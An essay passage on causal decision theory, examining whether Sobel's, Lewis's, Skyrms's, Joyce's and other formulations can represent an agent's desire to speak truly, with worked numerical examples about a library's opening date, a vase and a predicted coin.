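$$EU(A) = \sum_{w} Cr(A \;\Box\!\!\to w)\,V(w)$$

This looks more promising for Frank. A complete world includes both what he says and whether L is true, so its value can reflect whether he speaks truly. But to apply the formula, we have to ask whether an entire world would be a causal consequence of his answer, which Schwarz finds a strange question. Most of what happens in a world where Frank denies L, including everything before his denial, is not a consequence of that denial. Schwarz would therefore say that the whole world is not a consequence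 of it either.

If no whole world is ever a causal consequence of an act, only Sobel's first clause can apply. A world then gets weight only to the extent that the agent thinks it is the actual world. The formula becomes

$$EU(A) = \sum_{w \in A} Cr(w)\,V(w)$$

where the sum is over the worlds in which the agent does A. It happens to give the right answer when Frank knows that L is true and is about to affirm it. As in the example where he expects to give in to pressure, however, the result depends on what he expects to do.

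Schwarz shows how serious the problem can be with an agent who must choose between $1.00 and $0.50. She cares only about money, but is 90% confident that she will take the smaller amount.

| Option | Credence that she takes it | Value | Expected utility by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Take $0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | **0.45** |

By this formula she should take the 50 cents. (Schwarz's post prints 0.4 where the table has 0.45, but the conclusion is the same.) Any option that she is certain not to choose gets an expected utility of 0, however good or bad it would be. With losses, the formula can favor the option she is less likely to choose. Suppose she must lose either $1 or $10, and is 95% confident that she will choose to lose $1. The smaller loss gets −0.95 and the larger one gets −0.50, so by the formula she should choose to lose $10.

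A defender of Sobel could reply that whole worlds are at least sometimes causal consequences of acts. Schwarz's main argument does not depend on how often this is true. He compares Sobel's conditional with the ordinary counterfactual, assuming for simplicity that there is always exactly one world that would be actual if the agent did A.

Suppose first that Sobel's conditional is true of every world that would be actual if the agent did A. The causal restriction then makes no difference, and the theory is the same as that of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, which has no such restriction.

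Suppose the restriction sometimes excludes a world that would be actual if the agent did A, and that she gives some credence to being in such a case. With ordinary counterfactuals, the weights for each option add up to 1, because each way things might actually be corresponds to exactly one world in which she does A. When the restriction excludes some of these worlds, it removes their weight without giving it to any others. The total is then less than 1, so the result is not really an average of the values and is too close to 0. This explains the problem with Schwarz's agent who cares only about doing A, for whom the formula gives A an expected utility below 1.

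The problem is more serious than a general tendency to underestimate, because the formula can also rank options wrongly. Suppose every world that might result from option A has a value of 10, and every world that might result from option B has a value of 6. If the weights for A add up to only 0.5 and those for B add up to 1, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so the formula ranks B higher even though A is certain to turn out better. Subtracting 10 from every value reverses the ranking, since A then scores 0 and B scores −4.

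| | Value | Total weight | Expected utility | Value minus 10 | New expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | **0** |
| Option B | 6 | 1 | **6** | −4 | −4 |

The ranking is now reversed, although the agent's preferences haven't changed. Where to put 0 on a utility scale is normally a matter of convenience, like the choice between Celsius and Kelvin. If the weights for every option add up to 1, adding a constant c to every value adds c to every expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. If the weights for an option add up to T, adding c changes its expected utility by cT. In this example, A's expected utility becomes 5 + 0.5c and B's becomes 6 + c, so A ranks higher whenever c is below −2. Using the formula would therefore require choosing the right zero, and the agent's preferences don't determine which one that is.

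An obvious fix would be to divide each result by the total weight, so that the weights add up to 1 again. In the example, A would then get 10 and B would get 6, which is correct. But consider what happens if no whole world is ever a causal consequence of an act. The total weight for A is then Cr(A), the agent's credence that she will do A, and dividing by it gives

$$\frac{\sum_{w \in A} Cr(w)\,V(w)}{Cr(A)} = \sum_{w} Cr(w \mid A)\,V(w)$$

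This is the formula of evidential decision theory. It would work well for Frank, because it gives affirming L an expected utility of 0.9 if his answer is no evidence about L. But it also favors taking only the blue box in Newcomb's problem, the verdict that causal decision theorists set out to avoid.

### Adding a value for the act itself

Someone who wants to keep the restriction to effects could add a separate term for the value of the act. Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, describe a model of deliberation with this structure, although they go on to criticize it for other reasons. In their model, the total utility of an act is the sum of its intrinsic and extrinsic utility:

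$$U(A) = U_i(A) + U_e(A)$$

An act's extrinsic utility is the expected value of what the act causes. Its intrinsic utility is how much the agent wants the act for its own sake. In one of their examples, driving is fun but carries a risk of death, so it has both kinds of utility.

This works for the woman who likes walking. If walking is worth 2 to her in itself, she can add 2 to the value of its effects. It also works fairly well for someone who wants to be sincere, since she usually knows what she believes.

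Giving each utterance a fixed intrinsic utility doesn't work for Frank, because the same utterance is true in some worlds and false in others. Suppose he gives affirming L an intrinsic utility of 1 and denying it 0. The table compares these fixed values with his chances of speaking truly at different levels of confidence in L.

| Credence in L | Added term for affirming, denying | Chance of speaking truly by affirming, denying |
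|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 |

In the last row, the added term still favors affirming L, although Frank now thinks L is probably false. The term represents a desire he doesn't have, the desire to affirm L. Nozick's symbolic term had the same defect.

Frank could let the number change with his evidence, so that affirming L gets 0.9 when his credence in L is 0.9 and 0.2 when it is 0.2. This gives the right answers, but the added term is then itself an expected utility, calculated from how much he values affirming L if it is true and how much he values affirming it if it is false. Neither of these is the value of an effect, so he has given up the idea that expected utility calculations should count only effects, and now applies that restriction only to the other term in the sum.

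Kusser and Spohn also give a formula for cases where the values of an act A and a consequence B depend on each other, which lets an agent assign a value to A and B together. This formula doesn't help Frank if B must still be something that A causes, because he cares about the combination of saying L and L's being true, and saying L doesn't cause L to be true.

Frank can choose to affirm L, but whether he then speaks truly depends on something outside his control. This is a problem for another possible approach, which counts "truly affirming L" as an option and gives it a fixed value. If Frank could choose directly to speak truly, he wouldn't need to consider how likely L is.

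A strictly causal theorist could also evaluate Frank's decision instead of his utterance. The decision comes before the utterance and causes it, but whether it also causes the true utterance depends on how the dispute about Xanthippe is resolved. If the utterance and the true utterance are one event, the decision causes both. If speaking truly is something further that depends non-causally on the utterance, the decision may cause only the utterance, just as the jury that condemned Socrates may have caused his death without causing his wife's widowhood. It would be odd if Frank had to settle this question before he could know whether his desire was relevant. Someone who cares about how she makes decisions, for instance because she wants to decide honestly as well as speak honestly, would still have the original problem, since her decision does not cause itself.

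### The pleasure of having been honest

People often feel good about telling the truth. This feeling comes after the utterance and is clearly distinct from it, so even a strictly causal theory can count it. Could the theory represent Frank's desire as a desire for this feeling?

The feeling depends on whether Frank thinks he has spoken truly. If he affirms L when it is false and never finds out, he will feel just as pleased as if it had been true. But like the novelist who wanted her book published, he wants more than a comforting belief.

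The two desires can also lead to different choices. Suppose a hypnotist offers to convince Frank, after he answers, that his answer was true, whatever it was. If Frank wants only the feeling of having spoken truly, and that feeling has a value of 1, either answer now guarantees it. Affirming and denying L both have an expected utility of 1, so he has no reason to prefer affirming it. If he wants to speak truly, the hypnotist's offer makes no difference, and affirming L still has an expected utility of 0.9 and denying it 0.1.

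Kusser and Spohn raise a different difficulty, about where the pleasure comes from. How someone feels about an event often depends on how much she wanted it beforehand. When the Broncos score the first touchdown of the Super Bowl, one man watching exults and another gets nervous, because the first wants the Broncos to win and the second wants the Redskins to. In another of their examples, a woman is miserable about one pregnancy but very happy about another two years later, because by then she wants a baby.

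Presumably speaking truly pleases Frank in part because he wants to speak truly. If so, the theory cannot derive the strength of his desire from the expected pleasure, because how much pleasure to expect depends on how strong the desire is. Kusser and Spohn trace this objection to Joseph Butler, who argued against hedonism in 1729 that people take delight in things only because they already have particular affections towards them.

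The circle does not arise in most decisions. How much a walker wants to stay dry affects whether she takes her umbrella, but once she has taken it, the strength of her desire does not affect whether she gets wet. Desires usually affect the outside world only through what people do, though they can affect a person's feelings directly.

A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Let x be how much Frank wants to speak truly, and suppose this desire is to come entirely from the satisfaction he expects. Let satisfaction be worth 10 and its absence 0. Then x should equal 10 times the probability that speaking truly will satisfy him. But that probability depends on x. If it is x/10, the equation becomes

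$$x = 10 \times \frac{x}{10} = x$$

which is true for every x. The expected satisfaction is consistent with Frank's not caring about truth at all, with his caring a little, and with his caring a great deal. If the probability is instead x²/100, the equation has two solutions in the range from 0 to 10, namely 0 and 10. Kusser and Spohn observe that equations of this kind may have no solution, one solution, or several, and that even a unique solution would not be a derivation in the usual sense, because the desire appears on both sides.

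They reject the reply that satisfaction is just whatever we have when our desires come true, because people too often get what they wanted without feeling satisfied. Frank can speak truly and feel nothing, and he can also speak falsely and feel proud of his honesty.

Frank would still not be wrong to say he tells the truth because he enjoys it. Kusser and Spohn distinguish two senses of "because". The desire is one of the causes of the enjoyment, while the prospect of enjoyment is a reason in favor of the desire. They also think that a person who wants something should normally expect to find it satisfying, unless she has an overriding reason for wanting it, such as a moral one. If she keeps getting what she wants and it keeps failing to satisfy her, her desires are out of balance and something should change. But they doubt that anyone could choose her desires by solving such equations. Most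 people have no idea how satisfying it would be to be a free climber, let alone how satisfying it would be if they badly wanted to be one.

The circularity argument has limits. Whether someone likes an exotic dish may have little to do with how much she wanted to try it. If so, she can derive the value of ordering it from the expected pleasure in the usual way. Perhaps true statements also give some people a pleasant feeling whether or not they care about truth. The circularity would not arise for them, but the theory would still represent them as desiring the feeling, and the hypnotist could satisfy that desire with a lie.

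### Did Sobel intend the restriction?

Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant to restrict expected utility in this way. He finds the version in which no whole world is ever a consequence of an act too implausible to be what Sobel had in mind. He thinks Sobel must have believed that ordinary acts often have entire worlds as their causal consequences.

Schwarz suspects that Sobel did not realize he was strengthening the ordinary counterfactual. On this interpretation, Sobel thought the English phrase "if A were the case, B would be the case" already has a reading on which A brings B about, and he mentioned causal consequences only to indicate that reading. Schwarz says many people in the 1970s and 1980s seem to have believed in such a reading, but that it does not exist. If it did, "if Frank were to affirm L, he would affirm L" would be false on that reading, since his affirming L would not cause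 itself.

Reading conditionals as covering only causal consequences would also block an inference that ought to be valid. "If Frank affirmed L, Tim would wave" should entail "If Frank affirmed L, either Tim would wave or Frank would affirm L." But Frank's affirming L makes the either-or statement true without having to cause anything, so it is doubtful that its truth would be an effect.

Other evidence supports this interpretation. Gallow quotes a 1986 passage in which Sobel explains his conditional as meaning that, if A were the case, then C might be the case with a certain chance. Sobel does not say there that C must be an effect of A. In the same article, he wrote that the differences between his theory and Lewis's were not great. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that Lewis also considered the differences among the early versions of causal decision theory relatively negligible,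 although Rabinowicz himself found this attitude too ecumenical and argued against it in 1982. A theory that counted only effects would have differed from Lewis's even in cases as simple as the walk before dinner, where, by Gallow's account, Lewis's theory counts the value of walking. However, the definition that Schwarz cites, which he finds in two of Sobel's papers, does contain the causal condition.

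Gallow thinks the founders' talk of effects was mostly a slip, made before philosophers had carefully separated two causal relations. One holds between particular events, as when a throw causes a window to break. The other is influence, as when whether you catch a bus affects when you arrive. In the window example, your throw would cause the breaking, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. Gallow argues that causal decision theorists meant to tell agents to ignore what they cannot influence, not to care only about the effects of their acts. Frank cannot influence whether L is true, but how he answers is up to him, so this principle gives him no reason to ignore whether his answer would be true.

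## Which causal decision theories can represent the desire?

The other main versions of CDT can all represent Frank's desire, though they put it in different parts of the calculation. To compare them, suppose someone asks Frank whether the town library opened before 1900, and he has to answer yes or no. Let p be the proposition that it did. Frank is 80% confident of p, and nothing he says now can change when the library opened. A true answer is worth 1 to him and a false one 0, and we assume for now that he cares about nothing else.

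### A table of states and outcomes

One way to define CDT, which Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sets out, is to use an ordinary decision table and require the states to be causally independent of the options. In a table like Savage's, with outcomes that mention speaking truly, Frank's choice looks like this:

| | p (Cr = 0.8) | not p (Cr = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | speaks truly (V = 1) | speaks falsely (V = 0) |
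| Say no | speaks falsely (V = 0) | speaks truly (V = 1) |

Saying yes has an expected utility of 0.8 and saying no has 0.2. If someone offers Frank a payment worth g for saying no, both values in the second row rise by g, so the expected utility of saying no becomes 0.2 + g. He should take the money if g is greater than 0.6.

The causal requirement applies only to the columns, and the library's opening date meets it. Each cell describes what Frank gets if he takes a given option in a given state, whether or not the option causes it.

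Savage's proof needs preferences among all the functions from states to consequences. This caused trouble when consequences named the act, but it causes less here. Two states and two consequences make four functions, and Frank's two answers are two of them. A third gives "speaks truly" in both states, which Frank could achieve by reading out the answer from a reliable history of the town. The fourth gives "speaks falsely" in both, which he could achieve by looking up the answer and giving the opposite one.

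The values have to go in the cells because they can't be split into one value for the answer and another for the fact that add up to them. In Gallow's version of the case of the woman who likes walking, by contrast, the walk and the cake each add 2: a walk followed by cake is worth 4, a walk followed by jello 2, staying at home with cake 2, and staying at home with jello 0. Whenever the values in a two-by-two table are sums of this kind, the two diagonals have the same total, as they do here (4 + 0 = 2 + 2). In Frank's table, one diagonal adds up to 2 and the other to 0. A theory can therefore represent his desire only if it assigns values to combinations of an act and a state.

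### Counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper's formula weights each outcome by the agent's credence that it would come about if she took the option:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} Cr(A > O)\,V(O)$$

"If Frank said yes, he would speak truly" is true if p is true, because the library would have opened on the same date whatever he said. Frank's credence in this counterfactual is therefore 0.8, and his credence that he would speak truly if he said no is 0.2. His desire is represented by the value he assigns to the outcome "speaks truly", and the counterfactual can be true even if his answer causes nothing.

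Robert Stalnaker had suggested a slightly different formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{S} Cr(A > S)\,V(A \text{ and } S)$$

Here the counterfactuals are about states. Frank is 80% confident that p would be true if he said yes, and saying yes when p is true is worth 1. The result is again 0.8, but the desire is now represented by the value of an act and a state together, as in the table.

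Both formulas depend on how one reads the counterfactuals. The blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* describes someone who would like to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining, and has almost decided to stay in because it is raining heavily. In ordinary English, a friend might truly say of her, "If she went for a walk, it wouldn't be raining." The friend is reasoning backwards from the walk to the weather that would have led her to take it, which philosophers call a backtracking reading. If she used this reading in the formula, she would expect a dry walk and go out in the rain.

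Frank could make the same mistake. He might think that if he said no, he would have read somewhere that the library opened in 1905, so he would probably be right. On this interpretation of the conditional, either answer would probably be true. Causal decision theorists instead hold the library's history fixed and change only what Frank says.

The formulas also require a fact about what would happen. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both get a credence of 0, so the bet gets an expected utility of 0, the same as declining it. Frank's desire could disappear in the same way if he had to predict how a coin would land when he tossed it after answering.

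### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's formula, which he published in 1981, avoids this problem. It replaces the counterfactuals about outcomes with dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how what the agent cares about depends on the available options:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{K} Cr(K)\,V(A \text{ and } K)$$

Frank takes two dependency hypotheses seriously: that p is true whichever answer he gives, and that p is false whichever answer he gives. His credence is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Saying yes is worth 1 if the first is true and 0 if the second is, so its expected utility is 0.8.

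Lewis's hypotheses can also specify chances. In the coin example, heads would have a chance of 1/2 under K whatever Frank predicts. Predicting heads is then worth 0.5, and his desire counts even though there is no fact about how the coin would have landed.

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid relying on counterfactuals because English uses them ambiguously. In his version, K is a full specification of the factors that the agent cannot influence, and C is a specification of factors that she can:

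$$EU(A) = \sum_{K} Cr(K) \sum_{C} Cr(C \mid K \text{ and } A)\,V(C \text{ and } K \text{ and } A)$$

If Frank simply speaks, K settles whether p is true, and C makes no difference to anything he cares about. Suppose, however, that he has to answer on a keypad that registers the wrong answer one time in ten, and that he wants the registered answer to be true. C is then the answer that the keypad registers. If p is true, pressing "yes" has a 90% chance of registering a true answer, and if p is false it has a 10% chance. The results are

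$$EU(\text{press yes}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$
$$EU(\text{press no}) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

A payment worth more than 0.48 is now enough to make him press "no", because the keypad has made "yes" less likely to register a true answer and "no" more likely to.

Skyrms's K may be much more detailed than Lewis's, since it covers everything outside Frank's influence, but the extra detail doesn't change the expected utility of saying yes. Suppose K also specifies whether a brewer founded the library, and Frank's credence of 0.8 in p divides into 0.5 with a brewer and 0.3 without. Saying yes still has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8. Gallow proves more generally that, under certain assumptions about chance, splitting the hypotheses more finely leaves every expected utility unchanged.

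### Moving credence between worlds

James Joyce's version, like Sobel's later work, uses a supposition function called imaging. To suppose that Frank says yes, we take each world in which he says no and move its credence to the world, or worlds, that might have been actual if he had said yes. The expected utility of saying yes is the average value of the worlds, weighted by these new credences. Suppose Frank thinks there is a 70% chance that he will say yes, independent of p.

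| World | Credence now | Supposing he says yes | Supposing he says no | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes, p | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Says yes, not p | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Says no, p | 0.24 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Says no, not p | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

The 0.24 in the third row moves to the first row, because if Frank had said yes in that world, p would still have been true. Saying yes gets 0.8 and saying no gets 0.2. Imaging moves credence without losing any, so the weights for each option add up to 1, and the result would be the same if Frank were almost certain to say no. Under Sobel's strictly causal formula, by contrast, the result depended on what Frank expected to say.

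Evidential decision theory gives the same numbers using conditional credences. Frank's credence that he will speak truly is 0.56/0.70 = 0.8 given that he says yes, and 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 given that he says no. The two kinds of theory agree because his answer is no evidence about when the library opened.

### What K has to say

Lewis's formula works for Frank, but Lewis's informal description of K seems not to fit Frank's case. Lewis wrote that K specifies how the things the agent cares about "do and do not depend causally" on what the agent does. Frank cares about speaking truly. On Lewis's account, one thing can depend causally on another only if the two are distinct, and Frank's speaking truly is not distinct from his answer. It therefore does not depend causally on his answer, even though his answer makes a difference to whether he speaks truly.

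Suppose we take the description literally and let K specify only causal dependence. Then, no matter when the library opened, the true K is that nothing Frank cares about depends causally on his answer. With only one K, Lewis's formula reduces to V(A), the value of the act, which Lewis calculates with credences conditional on the act, as Jeffrey does. Frank would get 0.8 and 0.2, but only because the theory would treat his desire as evidential decision theory does.

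Another literal reading does more damage. If Frank's answer has no causal influence on whether he speaks truly, then "speaks truly" and "speaks falsely" seem to qualify as states, and a causal decision theorist should hold their probabilities fixed. From the table of worlds, Frank's overall credence that he will speak truly is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Holding this fixed gives

$$EU(\text{say yes}) = EU(\text{say no}) = 0.62$$

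A penny would then be enough to make him say no. This repeats the mistake of the student who held fixed the probability of passing her exam and concluded that she should not study.

It is hard to say which rule these states break. Schwarz's chapter distinguishes logical, causal and probabilistic independence. "Speaks truly" is logically independent of Frank's options, because he could speak truly or falsely with either answer. By the strict standard, it is causally independent of them too. It is not probabilistically independent, since his credence in speaking truly is 0.8 given that he says yes and 0.62 overall. But probabilistic independence is the evidential theorist's requirement. A causal theorist can't adopt it without also rejecting the usual table for Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the blue box are evidentially connected to the choice.

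Lewis's technical definition solves the problem. It begins with a set of states that meets two conditions. First, the states must describe matters distinct from the agent's choice. This rules out "speaks truly", because Frank's answer is part of his speaking truly. Second, the set must be what Lewis called rich, meaning that an act and a state together settle everything the agent cares about, so that adding K makes no difference to the value:

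$$V(A \text{ and } S \text{ and } K) = V(A \text{ and } S)$$

The states p and not p meet both conditions. The library's opening is distinct from Frank's answer, and once we know what he said and whether p is true, we know whether he spoke truly. K then specifies the chance each state would have if he gave each answer. Since the opening date is a matter of history, K gives p a chance of 1 or 0, whatever he says.

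K settles whether p is true, so V(A and K) includes the value of saying p when p is true. The theory doesn't have to treat speaking truly as an effect. Gallow concedes that Lewis's informal description seems to presuppose an agent who cares only about states and not about which act she performs. He argues that this doesn't change what the theory recommends, because its outcomes are combinations of acts and states. In the example of the walk before dinner, if cake and jello are equally likely, Lewis's formula gives 3 for walking and 1 for sitting at home, and the difference of 2 is the value of the walk.

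Later descriptions of K are sometimes helpfully looser. In the talk slides *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) describes K as specifying how things the agent cares about "might depend on what she does". Because this description omits the word "causally", it fits Frank's desire directly. However, the same slide begins with a slogan that doesn't fit the desire, which is that agents should choose actions that causally promote desirable outcomes.

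### Truth in a causal graph

Some causal decision theorists use graphs instead of dependency hypotheses. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. If Frank's confidence in p comes from an old photograph of the library, the graph has an arrow from the opening date to the photograph and another from the photograph to Frank's answer. Another node represents whether he speaks truly, with arrows to it from both the opening date and his answer.

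Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions on graphs like this. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* revisits and extends the proposal. An intervention sets a variable from outside and makes it independent of whatever normally influences it. Schwarz illustrates this with an experiment in which researchers pay people to do something that health-conscious people tend to do anyway. The payment explains their behavior, so it is no longer evidence that they care about their health. On Schwarz's account of the proposal, everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and the dispute between the evidential and causal theories is not really about norms.

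Setting Frank's answer to "yes" by an intervention deletes the arrow from the photograph to the answer. The opening date keeps its probability, so p is still 80% likely. The truth node is true exactly when the answer matches the date, so it is also 80% likely to be true. If we set the answer to "no" instead, the truth node is only 20% likely to be true.

These numbers are right, but the arrow from the answer to the truth node is questionable. An ordinary causal arrow connects distinct things, and Frank's answer does not cause his speaking truly. In an ordinary causal graph, an intervention could set any node without changing the others, just as someone could swap the photograph without changing the date. But nothing could set the truth node to "true" while Frank said yes and the library had opened in 1905.

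We can solve this by removing the node and letting V depend on the answer and the opening date together. All the remaining arrows are causal, and the expected utilities don't change, because the deleted node only recorded whether the answer matched the date. The solution is the same as in Lewis's theory, since the causal part of the model covers distinct matters and the value function covers their combination.

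### Is a theory like this still causal?

Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2013 that the "cause" in causal decision theory is what Lewis called causal dependence, which Hitchcock considers "a genuine causal relation in its own right". Causal dependence is non-backtracking counterfactual dependence between distinct events. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Hitchcock says the theory does not use actual causation, the relation that holds when one particular event causes another.

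Hitchcock's case relies on examples where there is actual causation without counterfactual dependence, such as the one with two rocks and a window. Your rock breaks the window, but the window would have broken anyway. That makes it hard to define actual causation with counterfactuals, but it is also why a decision theory based on counterfactuals correctly implies that throwing is a waste of effort.

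Gallow adds that actual causation and influence have different uses. If your rock broke the window, you may owe the owner a new one, because responsibility depends on actual causation. But you still had no control over whether the window broke, since that would require influence. Decisions are about what one controls, so CDT has good reason to use influence.

This answer does not quite cover Frank's case, because causal dependence still requires distinct events, and his speaking truly is not distinct from his speaking. Hedden's argument from constitution addresses this problem. An act depends on itself counterfactually but not causally, so a theory based on counterfactuals counts a good outcome in favor of an act that constitutes it. Hedden suspects that Lewis's theory does not, because he reads Lewis's K as including everything that does not causally depend on the agent's acts, which might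 include the acts themselves.

In Frank's case, if K included both p and the fact that Frank speaks truly, K would entail that he says yes. He could not say no while K was true, so V(say no and K) would be undefined, and Lewis's formula would give no verdict on saying no.

Gallow replies that Hedden conflates two descriptions of K. Skyrms described it as specifying what is outside the agent's influence, and Lewis as specifying how the things she cares about depend on her acts. Neither description includes how the agent chooses, and Lewis explicitly required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every option. The texts support Gallow's reading on this point. Hedden's argument refutes the slogan that an act is only as good as its effects, but the founders' formulas do not conform to it.

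For Gallow, the theory is causal because it holds fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. Similarly, *Decision, causality, and predetermination* evaluates an option by the probability of a good outcome in worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect.

Definitions of this kind need one refinement before they work for Frank. Gallow describes the relevant counterfactuals as holding fixed everything except the agent's choice and what it causally influences. Suppose Frank says yes and p is true, and ask what would have happened if he had said no. The library's opening date should stay the same. But it seems that his speaking truly should stay the same too, since it is neither his choice of answer nor, on the strict view, something his answer causally influences. They can't both stay the same, because saying no when p is true is speaking falsely. If we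 held fixed that he speaks truly and changed the date, his denial would have been true, which is absurd.

Under Lewis's requirement that states be distinct from the choice, K should specify the opening date rather than whether Frank speaks truly. Hedden suggests a simpler rule with the same result, that K could specify how things are in ways *counterfactually* independent of the choice. The opening date is counterfactually independent of Frank's answer, but whether he speaks truly is not. A theorist can adopt either rule but needs some rule, and calling a theory "causal" does not determine which.

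### What depends on the name

Much of the dispute is about terminology, as Hedden partly accepts. He classifies Joyce's theory as counterfactual and complains only that Joyce "should not self-identify as a 'causal' decision theorist". Hedden prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula, which agrees with those of Lewis and Skyrms if there is always a fact about what would happen if the agent chose a given act, and if outcomes are combinations of acts and states that settle everything the agent cares about. Frank's choice about the library meets these conditions, so renaming the theory would not change his answer.

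The label does affect which theory an objection refutes. Schwarz says that Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* targets the strictly causal kind of theory. An objection that depends on that theory's restriction to effects does not apply to the formulas of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms or Joyce.

Causal decision theorists also disagree about cases in which even the chances are indeterminate. Joyce asks how likely it is that a child you never had would have become a dentist, and thinks there is no answer. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas need a definite chance for each option, though Lewis had misgivings about assuming that there always is one. Joyce requires only that the agent's credence, supposing she takes the option, lie within certain limits. Suppose Frank is considering making a prediction. He is 50% confident that it would have a 40% chance of being true if he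 made it, and 50% confident that it would have no definite chance. The lower limit counts only the definite chance of truth, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The upper limit subtracts only the definite chance of falsehood, which gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If a true prediction is worth 1, making it can have an expected utility anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7.

Hedden also thinks that if there are gaps in the facts about what would happen, there will be gaps in the facts about chances. One of his suggestions for such cases is to adopt imaging, Joyce's approach. Joyce calls himself a causal decision theorist and sides with Hedden on this issue, so it does not divide causal theorists from counterfactual theorists.

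Counterfactual and causal dependence could also differ if the laws of nature are deterministic. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024) treats the counterfactual version as the classic formulation of CDT and notes this difficulty. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, if Frank had answered differently in a deterministic world, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Some philosophers conclude that the laws or the past can depend counterfactually on a choice that has no causal influence on them. Gallow rejects this, because he defines the relevant counterfactuals as holding fixed whatever the choice does not influence. On either view, the library's opening date does not depend on Frank's answer, but the disagreement matters when a truthful speaker has to answer a question about the laws themselves.

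## What if the truth of a statement depends on making it?

What Frank says about when the town library opened has no effect on when it opened. Other statements are less independent of the speaker. If Frank says "I will break this vase" and then breaks it, he has made his own statement true. If someone predicted his answer to a question and arranged things accordingly, his answer is evidence about whether it is true, but it doesn't affect whether it is true. A witness who says she means to answer truthfully is talking partly about that very answer.

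### Making one's words true

Suppose Frank has just announced that he will break a vase, which is worth 5 to him intact. As before, a true statement is worth 1 to him, a false one −9, and silence 0. If he now breaks the vase, he ends up with 1 − 5 = −4, compared with −9 if he leaves it alone. So he should break it, and the same goes for any vase worth less than 10 to him.

He would have done better to keep quiet, since 0 is more than −4. But if the vase is chipped and worth only 0.5, announcing that he will smash it and then doing so comes to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so he should do both, only to add one more true statement. Giving credit only for answers to questions, as with the trivial sums, removes this reason to speak. If someone asks whether he is going to break the vase, he can say no, leave it alone, and get the same credit without losing the vase. But once he has said that he will break it,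 he still has a reason to do so.

An example from Elizabeth Anscombe helps show when an honest person would accept such a reason. Konek and Levinstein use it in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* to explain the difference between desires and beliefs. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what she thinks he is buying. If he buys margarine when "butter" is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down "butter" when he buys margarine, the mistake is in her record.

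Frank's announcement could be a statement of intention, like the shopping list, or a prediction, like the detective's record. If it states an intention and he leaves the vase alone, he has failed to do what he said. Suppose instead that he sees the cat on the shelf and predicts that the vase will be in pieces by midnight, but at five to twelve the cat is asleep in another room. If Frank then pushes the vase off the shelf himself, his prediction comes true, but he is behaving like a detective who slips butter into the man's basket to make her record correct.

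A plain desire to speak truly gives him a reason to push the vase all the same, since how the vase broke makes no difference to whether his prediction was true. Decision theory has no objection to such a desire. But many people who care about truthfulness want their words to fit the facts and have no wish to change the facts to fit their words. To represent them, V has to take account of how the truth of a statement depends on making it, which Lewis's dependency hypotheses can specify:

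| How the truth of the statement depends on making it | Example | Value if Frank wants to speak truly | Value if he wants only to report facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True whether or not he says it | "The library opened before 1900" | 1 | 1 |
| True only if he says it | "I will break this vase", when he would do it only to keep his word | 1 | **0** |
| False only if he says it | "Nobody will mention the vase today" | −9 | −9 |
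| False whether or not he says it | "The library opened last week" | −9 | −9 |

With this one change, Frank gains nothing by announcing something and then making it true. But he still has a reason to break the vase after announcing it, because a true announcement is now worth 0 and a false one −9. Setting the loss to 0 as well, whenever he could have made his words true, would go too far, because he could then say "I'll pay you back on Friday" to anyone and not care whether he did.

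A more careful rule would treat predictions and statements of intention differently. A prediction would count as true only if it would have come true even if the speaker had not acted to make it true. Frank's prediction about the vase would then count as false whether or not he pushes the vase, so he would gain nothing by pushing it. Statements of intention would keep their ordinary values, so he would still have a reason to do what he said he would. That is roughly what people expect of an honest person, although much of the ordinary reason to keep one's word is that the hearer relies on it, and that reliance is an effect of speaking. Someone who adopts this rule no longer simply wants to speak truly, because a prediction that Frank fulfils by pushing the vase is still true, though the rule counts it as false.

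### A coin that matches the prediction

A statement can also be correlated with its truth without causing it to be true. For example, yesterday a predictor forecast whether Frank would say "heads" or "tails" today, and then placed a coin under a cup. If it forecast "heads", it placed the coin heads up with probability 0.9. If it forecast "tails", it placed the coin tails up with probability 0.6. Frank knows this and is certain that the forecast was right. He has to say which side is up, and he values a true answer at 1 and a false one at 0.

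He has a 90% chance of being right given that he says "heads", and a 60% chance given that he says "tails", so EDT favours "heads".

CDT holds the position of the coin fixed, since nothing Frank says will turn it over. How likely it is to be heads up depends on the forecast, and his evidence about the forecast is what he expects himself to say. Let q be his credence that he will say "heads". Then

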